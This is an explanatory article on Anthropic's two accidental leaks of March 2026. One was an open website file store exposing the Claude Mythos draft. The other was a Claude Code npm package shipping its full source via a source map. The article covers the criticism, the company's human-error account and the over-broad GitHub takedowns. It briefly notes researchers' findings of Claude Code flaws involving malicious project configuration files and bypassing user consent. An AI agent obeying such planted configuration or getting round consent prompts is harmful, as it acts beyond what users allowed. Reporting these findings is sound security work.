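# Scrutiny of Anthropic's operational security after its March 2026 leaks

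## The two leaks of March 2026 and how they happened

In late March 2026 the American AI company Anthropic twice made its own confidential material public by mistake. On 26 March the business magazine Fortune reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files behind the company's website, including a draft announcement of a new AI model called Mythos, had been open to anyone who knew how to request them. On 31 March a security researcher announced that an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, contained the tool's readable source code. Nobody had to break into a system to obtain the files or the code. Anthropic attributed both leaks to human error, but they started an argument about its operational security, the everyday practices an organisation uses to protect its information and systems from exposure.

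Former members of OpenAI founded Anthropic in San Francisco in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a series of large language models, AI systems that produce text and computer code. Claude Code is a programming tool that uses these models. It runs in the terminal, a window for typed commands, where it reads and edits a project's files and runs commands. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, dates the tool's first release to 24 February 2025 and its general release to 22 May. By the time of the leak, it was generating revenue at an annual rate of $2.5 billion, according to VentureBeat (2026).

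Claude Code is a harness, the software around an AI model that gives it tools, instructions and limits. When a user asks for a bug fix, the harness sends the request and the relevant code to a Claude model on Anthropic's servers. It then makes the edit or runs the command in the model's reply, if the user's permissions allow it. Nolan (2026) points out in the Fortune report *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that some of the product's abilities come from the harness and not from the model.

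The model consists of its weights, which are numbers set by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Anthropic does not distribute Claude's weights, but it has to put some form of the harness on every user's computer. Someone with the harness's source code can study how Claude Code works and build something similar, but still needs a model to connect it to.

### An open store of unpublished files

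The first leak came from a content management system (CMS), the software a company uses to draft, store and publish material on its website. Anthropic used an off-the-shelf product from an outside supplier. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that blog posts, images and documents all went into one central store, which required no login. Visitors to the website saw only the pages Anthropic had published, but anyone with some technical knowledge could query the store directly for a list of its files and download them, including files that had never appeared on the site.

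The system made each new upload public, and typically gave it its own web address, unless the uploader set it to private. A draft could therefore be publicly accessible even if it did not appear on the website. Cybersecurity professionals who examined the material for Fortune concluded that Anthropic had apparently forgotten to restrict some documents it meant to keep private.

This kind of default works for most of what a company uploads to its blog, such as logos and illustrations, which will be published anyway. But with a confidential draft, omitting one step exposes the file, and nothing on the website looks wrong afterwards. Nolan adds that AI coding tools, including Claude Code, have made such stores easier to find because they can quickly write scripts that query an entire store and pick out patterns in the file names.

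Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the store. He put the number of files linked to Anthropic's blog that the company had not published on its news or research pages at close to 3,000. That total overstates how much was secret, because many of the files were banners, logos and other images that Anthropic had discarded or never used in past posts. Roy Paz, a senior AI security researcher at the security company LayerX, separately located and reviewed documents in the store.

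A few were much more significant, and the most important was the Mythos draft. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) describes its contents at length. The draft was structured as a web page with headings and a publication date, which suggests that it was part of a planned launch. In it, Anthropic said it had finished training Claude Mythos, "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The draft also used the name Capybara for a new tier of models, larger and more expensive than Opus, which had been the company's top tier. The two names appear to refer to the same underlying model.

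According to the draft, the model scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and expected it to be followed by a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company therefore planned to release it first to a small group of organisations, to give them a head start in strengthening their code.

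The store also held a PDF about an invitation-only retreat for the chief executives of large European companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was to attend the two-day event at an 18th-century manor, now a hotel and spa, in the English countryside. Guests would hear from lawmakers and try unreleased Claude capabilities. The PDF did not name the other guests. Another file, an image apparently meant for internal use, had a title that described an employee's "parental leave".

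Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on Thursday 26 March. The company then stopped the public from searching the store and retrieving documents from it, and Fortune published its first report at 10:25 pm Eastern time that day. Nolan does not say when the exposure began, so it is unclear how long the files had been open or how many other people had looked through them. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing a new model with early customers and called it "a step change". It announced the model on 7 April as Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations.

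### From a routine update to half a million lines of code

The second leak happened through npm, the public registry where developers download JavaScript packages. In March 2026 npm was one of several ways to install Claude Code, and Anthropic published new versions there every day or so.

The tool's programmers write it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, across some 1,900 files with meaningful names and explanatory comments. Before a release, a program called a bundler merges these files into one, cli.js, and compresses it by removing the comments and shortening the names. The compressed program still runs but is very hard for a person to follow. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* points out that users had always had this version on their machines.

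When a compressed program crashes, the error message gives a position in the compressed file, which means little even to the company's own engineers. They can find the corresponding place in the readable original with a source map, a debugging file that links the published code back to it. The map lists the names of the original files and records which line of which file each spot in the compressed code corresponds to. It may also include a field named "sourcesContent", which holds the complete text of every original file. *VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026), a paper on security checks for AI-generated code, classes a map with positions alone as a minor leak of information, but one with that field filled in as disclosure of the entire source.

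Source maps are therefore meant to stay inside the company. When a developer publishes a package to npm, the npm software packs up the project folder. The developer can list what to leave out in a file named .npmignore, or list what to include in the "files" entry of the package's settings. If neither keeps the source map out, npm publishes it with the rest of the package. Bun, the toolkit Anthropic uses to build Claude Code, generates source maps unless the developer turns them off, according to InfoQ. As with the CMS, someone had to take a deliberate step to keep the material private.

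Only the outline of what went wrong at Anthropic is known. Xie and *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026), a programmer's account written on the day of the leak and updated on 2 April, both blame a missing or incomplete .npmignore file. Both are reconstructions from outside the company. Xie also partly blames a known bug in Bun, an early theory that has not held up. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected Bun's development server for web pages, which Claude Code does not use. *Claude Code Leaked 512,000 Lines of Source* (2026) records that Boris Cherny, who leads engineering on Claude Code, also ruled Bun out.

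Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of the package on 30 March at 22:36 UTC (6:36 p.m. Eastern time), according to npm records that *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026) examined a few days later. Alongside the compressed program, the package contained a 59.8-megabyte source map named cli.js.map. Anyone who downloaded the package could open the map as ordinary text, or run a short script to turn each entry back into a separate file. The script produced about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of TypeScript. Both totals appear in the description of a public copy, according to heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026), and later reports repeated them.

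### Whether the map contained the code or pointed to it

Published accounts disagree about where the code was stored. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* and InfoQ both reported that the map pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage. According to Xie, the map itself contained the code, in its "sourcesContent" field.

If the map contained the code, one packaging error was enough to leak it. If the map only pointed to an archive, Anthropic must also have left a storage area open to the public, an error much like the one that had exposed the Mythos draft days before.

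The better evidence favours Xie's version. Penligent's *Claude Code Source Map Leak, What Was Exposed and What It Means* (2026) found that the makers of the public copies that appeared on 31 March described them as reconstructions from cli.js.map. Nobody can reconstruct half a million lines from a map that holds only positions and a link. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also says the discoverer decoded the files from the map and then published them. The map's size, 59.8 megabytes for 512,000 lines, is consistent with this too. That is about 117 bytes a line, which is ample for both the code and the position data, although a map without the code could also be large.

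The archive story rests on fewer sources than the number of reports suggests. SC Media's *Claude Code source code inadvertently leaked* traces it to an article in The Register, a technology news site, which relied on the discoverer, Chaofan Shou. Shou's post did link to an archive. Penligent reports that its address was on r2.dev, a domain that the internet company Cloudflare provides for storage that its customers have made public. The address alone does not show who owns the files. Shou may have put the archive there after decoding the map, and reporters may then have taken it for Anthropic's.

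Some doubt remains because Xie tested a scanner on a replica of the faulty package, not the package itself, and the original file can no longer be checked on npm. The most reasonable conclusion is that the map contained the code. A second opening in Anthropic's cloud storage is unconfirmed.

### Discovery, copying and withdrawal

Shou announced the find on X at 4:23 a.m. Eastern time on 31 March. VentureBeat describes Shou as an intern at the blockchain company Solayer Labs, and other outlets describe Shou as a security researcher. VentureBeat also wrote that Anthropic had released the update "earlier this morning", but the npm records and Anthropic's changelog, which dates version 2.1.88 to 30 March, contradict this. The map had been available for almost ten hours before Shou's post.

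The post drew more than 28.8 million views, according to The Hacker News (2026), and within hours developers had put full copies of the code on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. One of these repositories passed 84,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and 82,000 forks (copies that users make under their own accounts). These figures are a better measure of attention than of copies of Anthropic's code. For example, heise found that the repository it had first linked to soon held what appeared to be a rewrite in another programming language, Python.

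Anthropic confirmed the leak on 31 March and withdrew version 2.1.88 from npm. It published a replacement, version 2.1.89, at 23:32 UTC, about 25 hours after the faulty release. *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* reports that on 5 April npm still listed version 2.1.88 but returned an error when anyone tried to download it, and that the newest version contained no source map. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Users who installed Claude Code through npm on the night of the 2026 leak were also at risk from an unrelated compromise of Axios, one of its dependencies and a widely used JavaScript library for web requests.

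Withdrawing the package did not remove existing copies, so Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice under the DMCA, a US copyright law. Anthropic asserted in the notice that all or most forks of the main repository infringed to the same extent, and GitHub disabled the whole network of 8,100 repositories. Many of these were legitimate forks of Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. Anthropic soon narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 named forks, and asked GitHub to restore the others. By then developers had begun publishing rewrites of the tool, which are harder to remove on copyright grounds than direct copies.

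### Timeline

All times are Eastern.

- 26 March 2026: Fortune alerts Anthropic to the open file store. Anthropic closes public access, and Fortune publishes its report at 10:25 p.m.
- 30 March, 6:36 p.m.: Anthropic publishes version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm with the source map inside.
- 31 March, 4:23 a.m.: Chaofan Shou announces the find on X. Copies appear on GitHub within hours.
- 31 March, later in the day: Anthropic confirms the leak and withdraws the version.
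- 31 March, 7:32 p.m.: Anthropic publishes version 2.1.89.
- By 2 April: Anthropic narrows its takedown notice from 8,100 repositories to one repository and 96 forks.
- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview.

### What each leak exposed

Outsiders could examine only the leaked material. In the lists below, claims that no customer data, credentials or infrastructure were involved are based on Anthropic's statements.

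The file store, 26 March:

- Exposed: the draft announcement of Mythos, the PDF about the executives' retreat, the image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave, and a large number of unused images, banners and logos.
- Not exposed: the Mythos model itself and the names of the retreat's other guests. Anthropic said that the files did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture.

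The Claude Code package, 31 March:

- Exposed: the readable source code of the harness, including the instructions it gives to the model, switches for unreleased features, and internal names and performance figures for models. Xie reports that the map also contained the addresses of internal databases.
- Not exposed: the weights of any Claude model. Anthropic said that the release involved no sensitive customer data or credentials.
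- No public evidence of exposure: the code with which Anthropic trains its models, the systems on its servers, and its internal code beyond this one tool. Claims on social media that the company had leaked all its internal code went well past what the package contained.

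## The critics' case: a safety-first company that exposed its own files

Much of the criticism after the leaks concerned Anthropic's reputation and working habits, not the value of the leaked material. Some critics said the leaks did not fit the company's image as the careful AI developer. Others said the leaks gave customers reason to hesitate before letting Claude Code read their software, or that Anthropic lacked checks other large companies have. These arguments rest on different premises, and some are stronger than others.

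### The gap between image and practice

The charge of inconsistency appeared in the first day's coverage of the source code leak. Axios wrote that the leak added to doubts about how well a self-styled "safety-first AI lab" protects its own information, and ended its article by noting that the company had "just shipped its own source code to the public". Bloomberg's report, which Deccan Chronicle ran in India as *Anthropic Accidentally Releases Source Code for Claude AI Agent*, also raised questions about Anthropic's operational security and counted the leak as the company's second slip-up in a week.

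*Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, described the leak as "another misstep" for a company that had spent years presenting itself as taking "safety, governance, and risk more seriously than its peers". Sam Sabin, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter for Axios, believes that how AI companies secure their own systems now matters as much as how other organisations defend against hackers who use AI tools.

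The leaks contradict Anthropic's image only if "safety" includes keeping the company's own files private. In AI research, the word usually refers to what models do and what people do with them. Safety work might aim to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon or from acting against its developers' intentions. A company could be very good at this and still be careless with its website. Safety and security overlap in protecting model weights, because anyone who steals the weights of a dangerous model can run it without the developer's safeguards. Most of what Anthropic published about security before March 2026 starts from that risk.

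### What Anthropic had promised about security

In its July 2023 post *Frontier Model Security*, Anthropic wrote that developers must secure the most advanced AI models, and the research behind them, "to levels far exceeding standard practices for other commercial technologies". Its main recommendation was two-party control, in which nobody has standing access to critical systems and an employee who needs access must ask a colleague to approve it for a limited time. Anthropic compared this to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys.

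Anthropic recommended two-party control for "all systems involved in the development, training, hosting, and deployment" of frontier models, and said it was adopting the practice itself. Anthropic deploys its models partly through Claude Code, so a broad reading of that phrase would cover it. It is much harder to argue that the phrase covers the CMS behind a company blog.

Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the security half of ASL-3 is meant to stop most attackers from stealing model weights. Employees needed a second person's approval to access the weights. Anthropic also required additional reviews of some code changes, but only in repositories that held weights or security infrastructure. These controls are narrower than the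 2023 recommendation, and the report does not say that they cover the release of Claude Code.

The same report contains the passages that help the critics most. Anthropic wrote that protecting weights was "only one aspect" of its security programme, which also covered customer data and "protection of non-model-weight IP". Claude Code's source code fits that description, and the unpublished Mythos announcement arguably does too. Anthropic also listed "misconfigured cloud resources" among the ways an attacker might get in.

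An appendix describes the older, less demanding ASL-2 standard, on which the ASL-3 measures build. It requires regular reviews of suppliers' security, ongoing management of system configurations, and training for all employees in practices such as "proper system configurations". It also says that engineering should follow "secure-by-default principles", whereas Anthropic's CMS was public by default.

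Anthropic's summary of its December 2025 framework for complying with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, also mentions protecting model weights and responding to safety incidents. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February, about a month before the first leak. It treats security mainly as a defence against people who would steal or tamper with models. Anthropic committed to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections but stopped setting fixed lists of controls for more capable future models.

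Anthropic did not make a safety commitment in any of these documents to keep its drafts and source code private. It did say that its security programme protected such material and that its staff learned to configure systems properly. The inconsistency argument is therefore weak support for the claim that Anthropic broke a safety commitment, but stronger support for the claim that it fell short of its own description of its security practices.

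Anthropic's later wording gives the critics some further support. In the May 2026 version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, Anthropic defined security as preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of its models. But it also wrote that security is "fundamentally about the strength of the weakest link". It said the company needed to get "a large number of small things right", and a privacy setting on a draft is one of them.

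### A model for defenders, revealed by a wrong setting

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, saw an irony in the first leak. In the draft that Nolan described, Anthropic planned for Mythos to help defenders strengthen their code, yet the public learned about the model from a misconfigured CMS. Wildeford called this "exactly the basic security hygiene failure" that such models "were supposedly going to help defenders prevent".

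Wildeford's remark appears in *AI #162*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter about AI. It came at the end of a list of thoughts that were otherwise fairly sympathetic to Anthropic and praised the company for giving defenders access first. Mowshowitz was blunter and called the leak "a rather bad break of security", though he allowed that there were worse things to leak.

The comparison is looser than it sounds. The draft was about flaws in code, but the CMS worked as designed, and somebody at Anthropic left files on the public setting. A model that searches source code for bugs would not necessarily notice this.

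Anthropic could have found the problem without Mythos, however. Nolan noted that Claude Code can help search such a store, and Anthropic was already selling Claude Code, which makes Wildeford's point harder to dismiss.

### Whether customers should trust Anthropic with their code

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, was more concerned with Anthropic's customers. His short post of 6 April, *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that the leak was not a security breach. Gruber found this "Not exactly confidence inspiring", given the sensitive material people let Claude and Claude Code see. He wrote that the leak "undermines the message that companies should trust their source code to Claude Code".

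Claude Code works only if customers trust Anthropic, because it has to send parts of their code to the company. For many software companies, that code is among their most valuable property. Noles (2026), in *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents*, writes that Anthropic had marketed the tool partly on security. Its documentation emphasised that Claude Code asks for permission before it acts, starts with read-only access, and can run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach.

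Gruber's argument assumes that how Anthropic handles its own code indicates how it handles other people's. The connection is indirect, because the source map leaked when Anthropic packaged its own software for release. Customers' code goes to Anthropic's servers and does not pass through that step. Permission prompts and sandboxes are also irrelevant, since they restrict what Claude Code does on a user's computer and have no effect on what Anthropic puts in a package.

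The leak is evidence of how careful the company is in general. Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's servers, so they have to rely on indirect signs like this one and on formal audits. By May 2025 Anthropic held certifications that required audits under two widely used information security standards, SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. A customer has good reason to give those audits more weight than a packaging mistake, although they did not prevent the mistake.

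The trust argument applies more directly to the updates themselves. Because Claude Code can change files on a customer's computer, customers rely on Anthropic to know exactly what each new version contains. The leaked version included a file by mistake, and Anthropic withdrew it only after an outsider had announced the find. The file harmed Anthropic, not users, but a customer could reasonably ask what would have stopped a more dangerous one. IANS advised companies to ask their AI suppliers who signs off on a release and what would catch a misconfiguration before it ships.

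Noles notes that in February 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point disclosed serious flaws in Claude Code, involving malicious configuration files in a project and ways around the user's consent. For customers worried about their own machines, these flaws are more relevant than the later source code leak because, unlike the leak, they undermine the protections that Anthropic advertised.

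### Checks before release

Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher who had independently found the Mythos draft, made the most specific criticism. He told Fortune that large companies usually have "strict processes and multiple checks before code reaches production", which he compared to "a vault requiring several keys to open". At Anthropic, he said, "it seems that the process wasn't in place", so one misconfiguration or misclick was enough to expose the full source code.

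Paz also suggested that somebody had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. This differs from Paz's complaint about the process because it assumes there were safeguards to bypass. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed them. If the denial is accurate, the safeguards were in operation and still let the source map through, which supports the complaint about the process more than the shortcut theory.

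Paz was judging from outside the company and rightly hedged with "seems", but the known facts fit the complaint. In both leaks, a single omission was enough to make confidential material public, and no later step caught it in time. An automated check that blocks any package containing a source map from being published would have been a simple remedy for the second leak.

The comparison with other large companies is the weaker half of the argument. Nolan lists several that have made similar mistakes:

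- Apple revealed the names of forthcoming iPhones in 2018 through a publicly accessible file on its website, hours before the launch.
- Apple also released a redesigned App Store site in late 2025 with debugging files still active, so that anyone with a browser could read the site's internal code.
- Google accidentally put internal documentation at public web addresses.
- Misconfigured servers belonging to outside suppliers exposed data associated with Tesla vehicles.

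Apple's 2025 error closely resembles Anthropic's with Claude Code. So even very large, secretive companies either lack the checks Paz described or have checks that sometimes fail. For this reason, some security professionals thought the reaction was excessive. In IT Brew's *Anthropic code leak exposed Claude information* (2026), Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium described the leak as more of a "goof" than a disaster, and said that such leaks were not unheard of and that Anthropic's prominence made this one newsworthy. Dean Teffer, vice-president of AI at the security company Arctic Wolf, was surprised by the leak but found the hype "a little bit overblown".

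Paz's argument doesn't need the comparison, because Anthropic had set itself a similar standard. In 2023, it compared two-party control to a vault with several keys and wrote that "Even emerging AI labs, without large enterprise resources, can implement these controls". Anthropic was writing about the systems around its models, not every software package it publishes, so the leak does not prove that it broke its word. But the company understood the value of a second person's approval, and its release process still lacked a second check, human or automatic, that would catch this error.

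Anthropic's secure build process used SLSA, a framework that helps users trace software back to the company that produced it. This control would not have caught the problem, because version 2.1.88 did come from Anthropic. A person or program had to inspect the contents of the release.

Aaron Turner, an IANS expert, argued that if AI agents are going to underpin critical systems, their makers should treat them "with the same rigor as critical infrastructure". Anthropic had made the same comparison in 2023, when it urged governments to treat advanced AI as something close to critical infrastructure, though it was mainly asking for closer cooperation between companies and the state.

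Another criticism concerned Anthropic's use of AI to write its own software. Tangermann, in *The Fact That Anthropic Has Been Boasting About How Much Its Development…*, contrasted the leak with a claim made earlier in 2026 by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, that "pretty much 100 percent" of the company's code was AI-generated. No evidence has come to light that AI-written code or an AI agent caused the leaks, and Anthropic attributed both to human error. The speed of development does matter to Paz's argument, however, because almost daily releases gave staff more chances to forget any step that depended on memory.

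## Anthropic's account: human error, with more automation as the remedy

Anthropic disputed what the exposures meant, but never that it had exposed the files and the code. Its spokespeople described two separate human mistakes, neither involving an attacker. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, explained the second leak in more detail and said the answer was to automate more of the release process.

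### The company's statements

On 26 March a spokesperson told Fortune that an "issue with one of our external CMS tools" had made draft content accessible, and attributed it to "human error in the CMS configuration", Nolan reported. The second explanation, which places the fault with Anthropic rather than its supplier, is closer to the facts, because the system worked as designed and Anthropic's staff had not set the drafts to private.

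The spokesperson added that the problem was "unrelated to Claude, Cowork, or any Anthropic AI tools" (Cowork is Anthropic's AI agent for office work). AI was an obvious possible cause because several technology companies had recently had faults caused by AI-generated code or AI agents, and Anthropic had boasted of automating much of its own programming.

Anthropic also played down the files as "early drafts of content considered for publication" that did not involve its infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Nothing has contradicted this account of what outsiders could reach, but it describes the contents less fairly, because one draft announced a model whose hacking abilities worried Anthropic.

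Five days later Anthropic said that a Claude Code release had included "some internal source code". It called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved, and promised measures to prevent a repeat. Nolan, The Spokesman-Review and ITPro's *There was a manual deploy step that should have been better automated* all quote nearly identical wording, evidently from a prepared statement. "Some" understates the amount of code, which ran to about 1,900 files. Unlike the statement about the CMS, the quoted statement did not explicitly rule out a role for AI tools.

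### A leak or a breach

Both of Anthropic's incidents were leaks, meaning that the company left material where others could get it. A breach usually means that someone got past a protection, for example by using a stolen password or exploiting a flaw.

The distinction matters because after a break-in, a company has to find out how far the intruder got, close the way in and replace any passwords or keys the intruder may have seen. If Anthropic's account is right, it had no intruder to look for in March. Customers also had less reason to worry, because a packaging mistake does not give anyone access to the servers that process their code.

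But the distinction is about how the material got out, and the harm depends on what got out and who has it. A competitor can learn as much from source code Anthropic published by mistake as from code a hacker stole. A leak can even spread further, since a thief may keep stolen code private, while thousands of people could openly download this package.

Some use "breach" more broadly than Anthropic does. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, counts the accidental disclosure of personal data as a breach if it results from a failure of security. Mowshowitz called the CMS exposure a "security breach" while accepting that human error had caused it. Anthropic's phrase is accurate if it means that nobody broke in, but it does not show that Anthropic's security worked, because security includes keeping confidential material confidential.

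### Cherny's explanation

Cherny wrote on X about the leak that deploying new versions of Claude Code to users involved some manual work and that "we didn't do one of the steps correctly", according to PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site. In the posts that PiunikaWeb and ITPro quote, Cherny did not identify the step or say whether somebody skipped it or did it wrongly.

In another post, which ITPro quotes, Cherny wrote that the step "should have been better automated" and that the team had already made a few improvements, with a couple more on the way. PiunikaWeb adds that these included more "sanity checks", simple tests that a result looks as it should.

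Cherny also declined to blame a colleague, writing that mistakes happen and that a team should recognise that "it's never an individual's fault - it's the process, the culture, or the infra [infrastructure]". Another Anthropic employee, who posts as palcu, wrote that the company has "a blameless culture" and tells every new employee this.

Many software teams review failures this way, as do airlines and hospitals. The person who made a mistake usually knows the most about how it happened, and is likely to say less if an honest answer could get them fired. Punishing that person also leaves the conditions that led to the mistake in place, so the next person to do the task could repeat it. Reviewers therefore assume the employee acted reasonably given what they knew at the time, and ask why an ordinary slip could do so much damage.

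This makes sense for a product with almost daily releases, because even rare errors add up. If a careful engineer gets a manual step wrong once in 500 releases, and the team publishes 300 releases a year, the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − (499/500)³⁰⁰, or about 45%. Replacing the engineer with someone equally careful would not change that figure, but automating the step could.

Blamelessness protects only individual employees, however. Managers decide which steps to automate and how fast to release, so blaming "the process, the culture, or the infra" is a fairly serious criticism of Anthropic. Cherny's version is also more candid than the press statement, which gave "human error" as the whole explanation, whereas a blameless review would go on to ask why the error happened.

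"Never" is stronger than the reasoning requires, since most organisations that practise blameless reviews make an exception for recklessness and deliberate harm. Blameless review also works only if it leads to a lasting repair. An early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and whatever Anthropic learned then did not prevent a second leak 13 months later.

### Whether automation is the right remedy

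Cherny wanted to automate release steps that people were doing, whereas Roy Paz, the LayerX researcher, compared a good release process to a vault with several keys, which suggests requiring more people to approve a release.

Cherny has the better argument about the source code leak. A package either contains a source map or doesn't, and a program can check this the same way for every release. A second engineer would find the task as monotonous as the first did, and might eventually approve a release without looking.

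Automation would have been less useful for the CMS, where an automatic default exposed the drafts by making uploads public. Anthropic could have made new uploads private by default, if its supplier's product allowed this, but somebody would still have had to decide which files to publish. For that kind of judgment, a second person's approval makes more sense than automation.

Cherny was speaking for the Claude Code team, and the improvements he described concern its releases. The only remedy Nolan reported for the CMS was that Anthropic had closed public access to the store.

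### Did someone bypass the safeguards?

Anthropic denied Paz's suggestion that someone had taken a shortcut around the release safeguards. Paz inferred this from the contents of the package. Anthropic knew its own procedures but had an interest in showing that its staff had followed them.

Cherny's account fits the denial better than it fits Paz's suspicion of a deliberate shortcut, though it narrows the gap between the two. He described a step that went wrong, not an engineer knowingly avoiding a check. If the step was meant to keep internal files out of the package, a safeguard did fail, even if nobody meant to avoid it. If the step had some other purpose, Anthropic may have had no safeguard against this error at all. Either possibility reflects poorly on Anthropic, but there is no evidence that anyone took a shortcut deliberately.

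Some people suspected something worse than human error. *The Claude Code Source Leak*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, opened with speculation that one person might be behind both this leak and that of an internal memo a few weeks earlier. A commenter thought "enemy action" was possible but that overworked staff might also explain the leaks. The participants offered no evidence beyond the timing, which another commenter thought was probably a coincidence.

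### The Bun theory

An early technical explanation for the leak was a known bug in Bun, the toolkit Anthropic uses to build Claude Code. *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline from Kilo, which has a competing coding tool, repeats a report in The Hacker News that this bug was the likely cause. A user had reported on 11 March that Bun served source maps in production, the mode for finished software, even when it should have left them out. The bug report was still open when the code leaked.

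Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, replied that the bug affected only a development server that Claude Code does not use, and Cherny also ruled Bun out. The theory had been attractive because the symptom matched and the date was close. Anthropic had bought Bun in late 2025, so the bug would have been in its own tool.

Sumner had an interest in defending Bun, but there are good reasons to believe his denial. "Serving" a file means sending it to a browser that requests it, which is different from putting it in an npm package. The timing also counts against the theory. Anthropic published Claude Code almost daily, so a bug open since 11 March should have put source maps into many earlier releases, unless Anthropic changed its build process just before the leak. But version 2.1.88 is the only release from those weeks known to have contained one.

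### Too much AI, or too little

Other critics blamed AI-written code. Cherny had said that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions to the tool, and some developers concluded that nobody had properly checked its work. Santiago Valdarrama, quoted by Kilo, joked about the age of "AI-writes-everything-and-we-don't-review-anything". The opening post on LessWrong suggested that Claude wrote the scripts that build the package and a person reviewed them too casually, an explanation it called "more than plausible".

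Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion from Cherny's posts. If a manual step caused the leak, he wrote, "the issue was not too much use of Claude ...". This was a quip, but the argument behind it is that a person did the step that failed, and software could have done or checked it.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a person may have made the final mistake and an AI system may have written the packaging settings that made it possible. Cherny's explanation covers only the manual step. Anthropic has not said who or what wrote the settings that should have excluded the source map, so the theory about AI-written scripts remains speculation.

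The quip has a weakness too, because better automation need not involve Claude. Ordinary code can check for a source map, and does so more consistently than a language model. A model would be more useful for spotting problems that nobody had thought to write a rule for, such as a package that has grown by almost 60 megabytes for no obvious reason.

### The takedown notices

Anthropic's attempt to remove the copies led to another mistake. Many of the roughly 8,100 repositories that GitHub disabled in response to the takedown notice held none of the leaked code.

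The cause was the way GitHub groups copies. When a user forks a repository, the copy joins a network with the original and all its other forks. Anthropic's public Claude Code repository holds material such as documentation and examples, but not the tool's source code. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the repository Anthropic had reported, nirholas/claude-code, belonged to a network "connected to our own public Claude Code repo", according to Claw Times. Copies of Anthropic's public material were therefore in the same network as copies of the leak.

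GitHub does not normally disable a whole network. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised to leave forks alone unless a takedown notice explicitly included them. Anthropic's notice included them by asserting that all or most of them also infringed. According to PiunikaWeb, GitHub acted on that assertion and disabled the whole network because it had more than 100 repositories. The spokesperson's explanation covers why the innocent forks were in the network, but the notice applied to them because of Anthropic's own assertion.

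The developers affected included Theo Browne, whose fork contained only a proposed edit to a "skill" (a set of instructions for Claude), and Daniel San, whose fork contained only skills, examples and documentation. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, called the takedowns DMCA abuse and said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file one against something that breaks no copyright. His claim that the takedowns were illegal is doubtful, because the DMCA makes senders liable for knowingly false claims of infringement, and the evidence points to carelessness.

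Cherny wrote that the wider takedown "was not intentional" and that Anthropic was working with GitHub to fix it. Thariq Shihipar, also of Anthropic, blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a digest of a report by the technology site Ars Technica. After Anthropic narrowed the notice to that repository and 96 listed forks, GitHub restored the rest.

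So GitHub had disabled about 8,000 repositories that Anthropic did not, in the end, ask it to remove. GitHub may have wrongly disabled fewer than that, since some could have held leaked code that Anthropic had not listed. Anthropic corrected the error quickly, within about two days, but it learned of the error from the people affected.

Anthropic had already sent GitHub a takedown notice over Claude Code in March 2025, after the tool's first leak (Anthropic, 2025). According to the form, this notice was a revised version that Anthropic submitted because GitHub had asked for changes to the original.

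AI-written code also complicated Anthropic's legal position. US courts have held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and a takedown notice depends on a valid copyright. Kilo points out that if Claude wrote much of Claude Code, Anthropic's claim to those parts could be weaker. Cherny's remark does not by itself establish this, because it was about one engineer's recent work. Human programmers may also own what they contributed by selecting, arranging and rewriting a model's output.

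AI also made the takedowns less effective. A developer, Sigrid Jin, used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to rewrite the leaked program in Python. The rewrite, claw-code, gained 50,000 stars on GitHub in about two hours. Orosz noted that AI agents had made such rewrites trivial to produce, and thought that copyright probably did not apply to them. That is open to doubt, because copyright owners also control adaptations of their work, and a program translated directly from leaked code may count as one. Either way, Anthropic's narrowed notice covered only one repository and its listed forks.

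### What Anthropic disclosed later

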